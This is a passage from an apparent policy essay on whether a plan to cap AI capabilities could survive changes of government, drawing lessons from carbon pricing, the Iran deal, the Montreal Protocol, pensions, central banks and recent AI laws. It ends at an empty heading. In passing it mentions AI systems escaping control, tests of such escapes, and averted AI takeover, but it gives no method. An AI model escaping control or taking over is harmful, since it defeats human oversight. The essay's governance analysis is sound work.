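Electoral competition explains most of this reversal. Abbott's former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, said in 2017 that the policy had never really been a carbon tax and that calling it one was "brutal retail politics". Mining companies and other large emitters had lobbied against the scheme and gained from its repeal, but they needed Abbott's campaign to get it. Gillard's broken promise also gave voters a reason other than impatience to punish her.

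Public support for costly climate action had also fallen, but it fell before the carbon price began. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, regularly asks Australians whether global warming is a serious problem that justifies action now even at significant cost. Agreement fell from 68 percent in 2006 to 36 percent in 2012, then recovered to 45 percent in 2014, the year of the repeal. Voters had become less willing to pay while the parties were still arguing about how to design a scheme. If Parliament had passed the earlier version that failed in the Senate in December 2009, the price would have had a few more years to become established before Abbott moved to repeal it.

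The policy seems to have worked while it lasted. The economists Marianne O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated in 2014 that it had cut emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years. Abbott's government replaced the policy, which had raised revenue, with a A$2.55 billion fund that paid companies to reduce emissions.

Part of the idea has returned under a less provocative name. Abbott's plan included a "safeguard mechanism", which set loose emissions limits on large industrial sites from 2016. A Labor government tightened it in 2023. A little over 200 sites must now cut their emissions per unit of output, generally by 4.9 percent a year until 2030, or buy credits. As of 2026, Australia has this instead of a general carbon price. A repealed AI ceiling might return in a similar way. But although a country can resume cutting emissions after nine years, it may not be able to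 recall a dangerous AI system.

### The Iran agreement

The Iran agreement is the closest of these cases to Plan A, because rival governments accepted limits on a dangerous technology and let inspectors check compliance. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and keep it there for fifteen years. It also agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant for ten years. In January 2016, after Iran had shipped out or diluted nearly all its enriched uranium, the other side lifted many sanctions.

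Obama did not submit the agreement as a treaty. He could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, since 58 of the 100 senators later backed an attempt to bring a resolution against the deal to a vote. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators had told Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore the sanctions.

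None of the explanations from public choice fits this reversal well. Trump had promised his supporters that he would end the deal, but a CNN poll that month found that 63 percent of Americans wanted to stay in it. Groups opposed to the deal had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2015 and failed to stop it. No state or district had a veto. The agreement did lack American defenders, because the United States kept most of its ban on trade with Iran. Boeing, which had agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft, was among the few large US companies with much to lose.

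The United States left the Iran deal because it had replaced a president who thought the deal worthwhile with one who never had, not because of new evidence. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that these would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, as critics had already said in 2015. The reversal resembles the models in which parties alternate in office and value different things, except that here the parties disagreed about how to prevent a danger that both took seriously.

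Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them in July 2019. Under the deal, American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. By early 2023 their estimate was about twelve days. In June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions that September. In October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement, so no part of it was in force by 2026.

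The withdrawal caused only part of this. Iran chose to enrich far beyond any civilian need, and some of the limits on its centrifuges would have begun to expire in January 2026 anyway. Still, the United States gave up at least seven more years of limits that were working when it left.

Plan A would have one advantage over the Iran agreement, because China could retaliate against an American withdrawal much faster than Iran did. But most of the plan's technical effort goes into verification, which was not enough to preserve the Iran agreement. Inspectors could show that Iran was complying, and a president who disliked the agreement withdrew anyway. Chinese officials negotiating an AI agreement will know this history and may ask for congressional approval, which Obama could not offer Iran.

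## Long-range programmes that lasted

Some long-range programmes have survived several changes of government. A treaty has protected the ozone layer since 1987, a US law of 1983 is still raising the retirement age, many countries leave interest rates to independent central banks, and Britain has set limits on its carbon emissions years in advance since 2008. We can't infer from these cases, or from the four reversals, how often long-range programmes succeed, but we can compare the two groups to see what the survivors had that the failures lacked. If Horwitz is right that a policy must suit the incentives of the politicians who pass it, each of these programmes should have required little political sacrifice from them.

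### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and hairspray, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed a treaty to limit CFCs in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It is one of the few treaties that every country has joined, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement from the UN's World Meteorological Organization.

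The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to freeze their use of CFCs from 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move quickly because a stricter limit on a gas the treaty already covers is classed as an "adjustment". A two-thirds majority of the parties can pass an adjustment, and it binds the rest without another ratification. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

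The treaty also dealt with few companies. JBA Risk Management's *How humanity successfully averted an environmental catastrophe* points out that it covered a limited number of chemicals with a limited number of uses. Five firms made CFCs in the United States, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them. DuPont had opposed regulation for a decade and had shelved its research on substitutes around 1980 because the substitutes would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them without a law. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if there were a market. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, and ten days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A ban would move buyers from a cheap product that many firms could make to newer ones that only a few could make.

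Complying with the Montreal Protocol was also a bargain for the United States. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, so even a president who expected every other government to cheat had good reason to comply. If the United States halted AI training alone, however, it would bear all the losses from stopping and might still face a superintelligence built in China.

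Other countries had their own reasons to join. From 1990 the parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer that stayed out lost most of its customers. Since the early 1990s, a fund has helped poorer countries convert their factories. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

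When some House Republicans proposed delaying or scrapping the American phase-out in 1995, the industry's lobby defended the timetable because its members had already invested in substitutes. The main substitutes, HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2020 American manufacturers had newer products ready to replace HFCs too, and they supported the law to phase down HFCs that President Trump signed that December. The Kigali Amendment had added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

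The parties have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies stayed in place. The full report of its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. In November NOAA (2026), the US oceans and weather agency, still expected recovery later this century, although unusual weather had produced the seventh-largest ozone hole in 48 years of monitoring. The 2025 hole had been the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), so the hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success.

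An old exemption may slow the recovery. The negotiators left out gases that factories use up in making other chemicals because they assumed only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that much more escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Illegal production has also been a problem. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had banned production almost everywhere by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had largely fallen back. This is partly encouraging for Plan A, since outsiders detected the cheating without entering China and the authorities acted on it. But detection took about six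 years, more than half of the decade that Plan A is meant to last. At their November 2026 meeting the parties still could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

### A retirement age that rose later

In May 1981 President Reagan proposed a sudden cut in Social Security for people who retired at 62, from 80 percent of a full pension to 55 percent, starting the following January. The Senate voted 96 to 0 against such a cut. Less than two years later, Congress agreed to reduce the same pension to 70 percent, and Reagan signed the law on 20 April 1983. The second cut was smaller, and it also took effect much later. Congress made it by raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67 in small steps, beginning with people born in 1938, who were about 45 when the law passed. The full increase applies only to people born in 1960 or later.

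The losses looked small in 1983. Someone born in 1938 would lose about 1 percent of her pension twenty years later, which was worth about half of 1 percent in 1983 at a discount rate of 3 percent. Someone born in 1960 would lose about 13 percent, but she was about 23 and would not reach the new retirement age until 2027. Discounted over those 44 years, her loss was worth less than 4 percent of her pension. Few 23-year-olds join a pensioners' lobby, and most of the legislators who voted for the change would be out of office before she noticed it.

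Congress also imposed some costs immediately. It delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, brought forward payroll tax increases and began to tax the benefits of better-off pensioners. It had little choice, because the retirement fund could not otherwise have paid full benefits from that summer. Most of the package came from a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan, whose members were chosen by leaders of both parties, and this made it hard for either party to blame the other. The commission left about a third of the long-term gap unfilled. The House voted by 228 to 202 to fill it with the higher retirement age.

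No later Congress has stopped the increase. The increase did not need another vote or a yearly budget, because officials calculate each pension from the retiree's date of birth. A politician who wanted to stop it would have had to pass a law and find the money.

Another part of the 1983 law did not last. It reduced Social Security pensions for many people who also had a pension from a public job outside the system, because the ordinary formula treated them as lifelong low earners. Unions of teachers, police officers and firefighters campaigned against the reduction for decades, and President Biden signed its repeal in January 2025. The repeal, which also abolished a related rule, will cost about $196 billion over ten years. Public choice theory predicts this contrast with the higher retirement age well. The reduction affected a few million people with unions to represent them, whereas the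 higher retirement age affects everyone born after 1937 and there is no comparable campaign against it.

The law was supposed to keep the programme solvent for 75 years, until about 2057, but is now projected to do so for only about 50. The retirement fund will run out in the fourth quarter of 2032, according to the trustees' projections in The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026), and benefits would then fall by 22 percent unless Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* adds that the retirement and disability funds together peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020 and would last until 2034 if Congress combined them.

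*Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026), by CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, puts Social Security's 75-year shortfall at 4.42 percent of taxable pay, the largest in nearly half a century. It attributes much of the latest increase to new demographic assumptions, including lower birth rates. Rising inequality also contributed, because pay above the taxable maximum grew faster than the rest, reducing the share of earnings subject to the tax from about 90 percent in 1983 to about 83 percent.

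Social Security's trustees warn Congress about the shortfall every year, and Congress has not acted. Its inaction has kept the higher retirement age in place but has also let the trust fund run down. In 1983, legislators waited until a few months before the money would have run out. This time, the fund is projected to run out in the same quarter as a presidential election.

### Central banks

Independent central banks are the most common remedy for the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Prices rose by about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and by 7 to 9 percent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks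 did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

But Germans may have chosen both a strict central bank and low inflation because they disliked inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a central bank's independence depends on a financial sector that wants stable prices and has the political strength to defend the bank. He found that this support predicted low inflation better than the bank's legal status did. In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained almost none of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors, such as past inflation and openness to trade.

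Sudden changes give better evidence about cause. On 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the British general election, Gordon Brown unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Within weeks, bond prices implied that investors expected long-run inflation to be roughly half a percentage point lower. British attitudes to inflation could hardly have changed that fast. Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) examines the effect of political pressure on a central bank, using records of US presidents' contacts with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts and Bill Clinton had six. The paper estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would eventually raise prices by about 8 percent.

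Central bank independence therefore probably reduces inflation, but Posen's argument still helps to explain why independence lasts. Bondholders lose money when inflation rises, so an attack on a central bank can raise a government's borrowing costs within hours. But if a president attacked an AI regulator for keeping the capability ceiling too low, the share prices of AI companies would probably go up.

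The Federal Reserve has recently come under political pressure. President Trump demanded lower interest rates throughout 2025, and in August he tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed, revealed that the Justice Department had served it with grand jury subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations. Powell called the investigation a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. According to South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026), if Trump had succeeded in firing Cook, he would have been the first president to remove a Fed official since Congress created the bank in 1913.

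On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in her job while she fought the dismissal (Almazora, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). According to Rugaber (2026), in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, the ruling gave the Fed some independence from the president but did not define how much.

The court's other decision that day matters more for AI. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the justices upheld Trump's dismissals at other independent agencies and overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that protection from removal is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution". Congress could still create an agency to set the capability ceiling, but a president who wanted a higher ceiling could dismiss its leaders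 at will. The agency would have trouble claiming the Fed's exception, because the court linked that exception in 2025 to the tradition of America's first national banks.

### Britain's carbon budgets

The House of Commons passed the UK Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008. The Act required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below their 1990 level by 2050, and a Conservative government strengthened the target to net zero in 2019. The government must also limit total emissions for each five-year period by setting a carbon budget about twelve years before the period starts. An independent advisory body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the limit and reports to Parliament every year. Ministers can reject its recommendation but must explain why.

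| Period | Government that set the budget | Limit (million tonnes) | Emissions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | Labour, 2009 | 3,018 | 2,982 |
| 2013–17 | Labour, 2009 | 2,782 | 2,398 |
| 2018–22 | Labour, 2009 | 2,544 | 2,153 |
| 2023–27 | Conservative–Liberal Democrat, 2011 | 1,950 | Period not over |
| 2028–32 | Conservative, 2016 | 1,725 | Not started |
| 2033–37 | Conservative, 2021 | 965, now including international flights and shipping | Not started |

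Britain met the first three budgets, by margins of 1, 14 and 15 percent. The Act was only partly responsible. The financial crisis cut emissions in the first period, and power companies made most of the later reductions by replacing coal with gas and wind. Coal produced about 40 percent of British electricity in 2012, and the last coal power station closed in September 2024. These reductions did not require households to change their cars or boilers. Unlike Australia's carbon price, the Act itself imposed no charge, and legislators set its main target 42 years ahead.

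The procedures in Britain's Climate Change Act made a difference at least once. The Treasury disliked the carbon budget for 2023 to 2027, and ministers accepted it in 2011 only on condition that they could review it in 2014. But the Act allows a government to change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and only after taking advice from the Committee on Climate Change. The committee said they had not, and the government kept the budget. The courts have also ruled twice, in 2022 and 2024, that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful.

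Politicians found it easier to weaken the policies for meeting the UK's emissions target than to weaken the target itself. In September 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and relaxed plans to phase out gas boilers, but he kept the Climate Change Act, which sets the target.

Agreement between the parties ended as the costs began to fall more directly on households. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority. Ward (2025) disputes her case for repeal in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK, now a major force in British politics, also campaigns against net zero, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie put a motion for repeal on the Commons agenda for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament,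 *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such motions give an MP ten minutes to argue for a bill, and very few of those bills become law.

The Act remains in force for now. In February 2025 the Climate Change Committee recommended that the next carbon budget bring emissions to 87 percent below the 1990 level by 2040, and said this would help to cut household costs by £1,400 (Carbon Brief, *CCC*, 2025). In June 2026 MPs comfortably approved a carbon budget for the period around 2040, with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens in favour and the Conservatives and Reform opposed (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026). Even the Labour government now talks mostly about prices. In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" that focused on keeping bills low (Carbon Brief, *UK budget 2026*, 2026).

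A majority in the Commons could repeal the Act, and the House of Lords could delay the repeal by only about a year. The next general election must take place by August 2029. So far the Act has survived several changes of government, but all of those governments supported it.

### What a plan to slow AI could copy

Horwitz's rule fits these programmes better than their reputation for foresight suggests. Three of them either cost little or put the cost on people who had not yet noticed it. Central banks have sometimes imposed severe recessions, but politicians could blame somebody else for them. Plan A would be harder to sustain, because its costs begin at once and fall on some of the richest companies in the world.

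| What sustained the programme | Best example | Could Plan A have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that came later | US retirement age | For the pause in 2035, but not for the halt in 2029 |
| Companies that gained from the rules | Makers of CFC substitutes | Firms that are catching up, but probably not the leaders |
| Cheap compliance | Montreal Protocol | No; the growth forgone increases as AI improves |
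| Delegation | Central banks | Independent advice, but hardly a regulator safe from dismissal |
| Support from both parties | UK Climate Change Act, until 2025 | Possibly, though visible costs would strain it |
| Penalties for staying out | CFC trade bans | Yes, while few companies can make advanced chips |

Congress could handle the 2035 pause as it handled the retirement age, by writing it into the original law in 2029. The ceiling would then automatically stop rising in 2035 unless a later Congress voted otherwise. Suppose that each of the next two presidents has an even chance of wanting to lift the ceiling. If a president could do so alone, the ceiling would have a 25 percent chance of surviving both. If lifting it required a law, and a president who wanted one could get one passed only one time in five, the chance would be 81 percent. But while a pension office needs only a calculation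 to apply a higher retirement age, a ceiling needs inspectors, and a president could undermine it by leaving their jobs unfilled.

A permanent ceiling might also need an equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. AI companies could still sell systems below the ceiling, and between 2030 and 2034 they could sell better ones each year, but their investors would lose the growth they had paid for. The government could compensate them generously, because even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth trillions of dollars to Americans. But voters would notice the payments to rich companies more than the averted disaster. Companies would also have reason to threaten to oppose the ceiling again whenever the payments came up for renewal.

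Countries that joined an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to those that stayed out. This is the closest parallel to the treaty's trade penalties. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use them to make most of the world's supply. Refusing to sell would put pressure on most countries, but less on China, which has been building its own chip industry faster since the United States restricted its supplies in 2022. The threat would weaken if China succeeded.

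The British committee may be a better model for the United States than the Federal Reserve, because it advises ministers and does not need the power to overrule them. Congress could create an AI committee under its own authority, like the Government Accountability Office, which is led by an official who serves a 15-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss. The committee could recommend a ceiling each year, and the law could require the president to explain any departure from it in public. The committee could not set the ceiling itself. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the automatic cuts in the 1985 deficit law because the law gave executive power to the head of the Government Accountability Office, whom Congress could remove.

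Such a committee could also try to make the plan's benefits more visible. NOAA does this by estimating how much larger each year's ozone hole would have been without the treaty. In 2026 the difference was 1 to 2 million square miles, or 10 to 20 percent of the hole's average size. An AI committee could publish results from tests in guarded data centres of what systems above the ceiling would do if they escaped control. But ozone scientists can measure chlorine in the air and compare it with its peak in 2000, whereas the evidence for an averted AI takeover would rest on experiments that the restrained companies could dispute.

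## What has happened to AI rules since 2023

AI rules are more direct evidence about Plan A than rules on pensions or refrigerants, but they are recent. The table lists nine of the best-known AI rules in the United States, Canada and the European Union. None limits how capable an AI system may be, and all would cost the leading developers far less than a capability ceiling, so governments should find them easier to keep in place.

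| Instrument | Main duty | Promised start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Report safety tests to the government | January 2024 | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown controls, audits | January 2025; audits a year later | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2026 | In force since then |
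| New York RAISE Act | At first, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | 90 days after signing | Narrowed; due January 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Prevent discrimination by AI systems | February 2026 | Replaced by a narrower law due January 2027 |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Manage the risks of high-impact systems | No fixed date | Lapsed January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Documentation; safety tests for the largest models | August 2025 | In force since then |
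| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Risk management, human oversight | August 2026 | Deferred to 2 December 2027 |
| Trump's order on frontier models, 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | August 2026 | In place, but its terms were unpublished in mid-October |

Four of the nine rules started roughly on time, and a new president revoked one of those four within fifteen months. The nine are prominent rules rather than a random sample, and prominent rules attract opponents. Even so, they have fared much worse so far than ordinary federal programmes, for which Berry and colleagues found a yearly risk of 4 to 5 percent.

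### What a new president kept

President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, on AI developers and on cloud companies. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, which Winter and Bullock thought would amount to an occasional email from about five companies. The department never finished the rule. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, and he repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

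Some of the Biden programme continued without the order. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the government still tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, a process that began under Biden. The office that runs the tests is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The government's rules for its own use of AI changed more selectively. A 2024 memorandum told federal agencies to notify people affected by AI decisions and to offer them an opt-out, a human review and an appeal. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, keeping the appeals and human oversight but dropping the notice and the opt-out (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, *Between Niti and Nyaya*). Agencies must still keep inventories of the AI they use, as they have since December 2020.

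### Attempts to override the states

With little federal AI law in place, the states wrote their own. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. The vote overstates the opposition, which *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) treats as nearly unanimous. Senators had been negotiating a five-year version until the night before, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose.

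Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get the language into the annual defence bill. President Trump then acted alone, with an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state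 laws.

The main bill in Congress has left more power to the states with each version. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would override state rules on AI developers only where they cover risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. In November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan called for a federal floor, under which stricter state laws would stand.

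LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July and no later action. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The July version would require large developers to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would also let an under secretary raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. A later administration could therefore exempt some developers without Congress's approval, although the thresholds would still have to include those that pose a catastrophic risk.

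### Voluntary review with a threat behind it

The White House invited AI executives to a signing of its order on frontier models in late May 2026, then postponed it. The order was signed on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical. CIO Dive attributes the delay to industry pushback. *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), published by the lobbying firm BGR Group, compares the drafts and finds that the period for government access shrank from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The final figure is about four-fifths of the way from 90 days to 14, a compromise of the kind that Peltzman's model predicts.

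The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration allowed a wide release. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

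The administration opposed licensing, yet it was controlling releases within a month of saying it would not. But its control depends on whether officials are willing to use other laws against a company that refuses to comply. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the president could not have made the review compulsory without a statute. By November the public could use a newer version of Fable.

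Secrecy would make it easy to weaken the programme. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold that determines which models the programme covers is classified. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies invited to the White House agreed to terms that smaller laboratories had not seen. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. If officials raised the threshold so high that the programme covered no new models, hardly anyone outside the government and the companies would know.

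The voluntary promises may bind companies a little more than they appear to. WilmerHale advises its clients to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress and state attorneys general. Those officials have much more to investigate when a company breaks a published promise than when its framework is secret.

### California and New York: from safety duties to disclosure

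SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them.

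Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require audits or shutdown controls, and it does not ban risky releases. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

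New York's RAISE Act was also weakened between passage and signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, though developers still have to report incidents within 72 hours.

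The weaker laws did make it easier for other legislators to act. Illinois legislators added independent audits to their own bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the federal draft of June 2026 combined those audits with the published safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protection common to the three states. The leading federal bill therefore includes an audit requirement that Newsom rejected in 2024. Congress has not passed the bill, but a modest law can lead to a stronger one as well as substitute for it.

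### Colorado's two deadlines

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 covered organisations that used AI to make decisions about jobs, loans, housing and schooling. They would have had to run risk-management programmes, assess each system's effects and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the National Law Review, Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Legislators could not agree on the changes, so in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026.

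Companies continued to oppose the law as the second date approached. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state, and the Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the original law "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster 2026).

Colorado's replacement law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a shift away from broad governance duties and towards notice, record-keeping and human review. People who lose a job or a loan partly because of an automated system can correct false data about themselves and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. According to EPIC, many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt.

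### Canada's bill and Europe's delay

The Canadian government introduced its AI and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. Companies would have had to find and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, a term that the bill left for later regulations to define. Business groups called it vague, and civil society groups complained that the government had hardly consulted them. The bill was still in committee when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament suspended, which ended every unfinished government bill. Neither lobbyists nor voters ended it directly. The longer a bill takes to pass, the more chances unrelated political events have to end it, and this one had been pending for two and a half years. Canada still has a directive on automated decisions by federal departments, which the cabinet can amend.

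The EU has moved further than any other government in the table. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began that August. Rules for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. These systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses borrowers (Euronews, 2025).

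In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028.

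The same amendment made other parts of the Act stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a bigger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes new bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. New systems that generate images, sound or text have had to mark their output as artificial since August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), older systems got only four more months, until 2 December.

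### Legal form and durability

In a November 2026 study, Gaikwad and colleagues find that inventories ordered by the executive came quickly and persisted across administrations. Rights that officials granted by memorandum also came quickly but were easy to revoke, while rights in statutes came slowly but lasted. They conclude that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts", which is similar to lawyers' expectation that a statute will outlast an order.

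The evidence for this is thin. The comparison is one paragraph in a study mainly about North Carolina, and it uses a few federal, European and Canadian examples without measuring how long any of them lasted. Its main example of a durable statute is the EU's high-risk rules, which do not bind anyone yet. Colorado's statute lasted three days short of two years, longer than Biden's order, but the order at least produced some reports.

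The federal examples suggest that whether a rule lasts depends on how much work it requires as well as on its form. The inventories and the notice duty both began as instructions from the executive, but only the inventories lasted. An inventory requires an office to keep a list, while an opt-out requires it to run a second process for everyone who refuses the first. Congress had also written the inventories into law in December 2022, so a memorandum could no longer end them.

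Gaikwad and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that a rule may survive but do little. Under North Carolina's policy, agencies "shall provide notice" to people affected by AI, but the policy creates no enforceable right. They also cite a review that could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. Counting the rules still in force would therefore overstate how well governments follow them.

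### Why governments changed course

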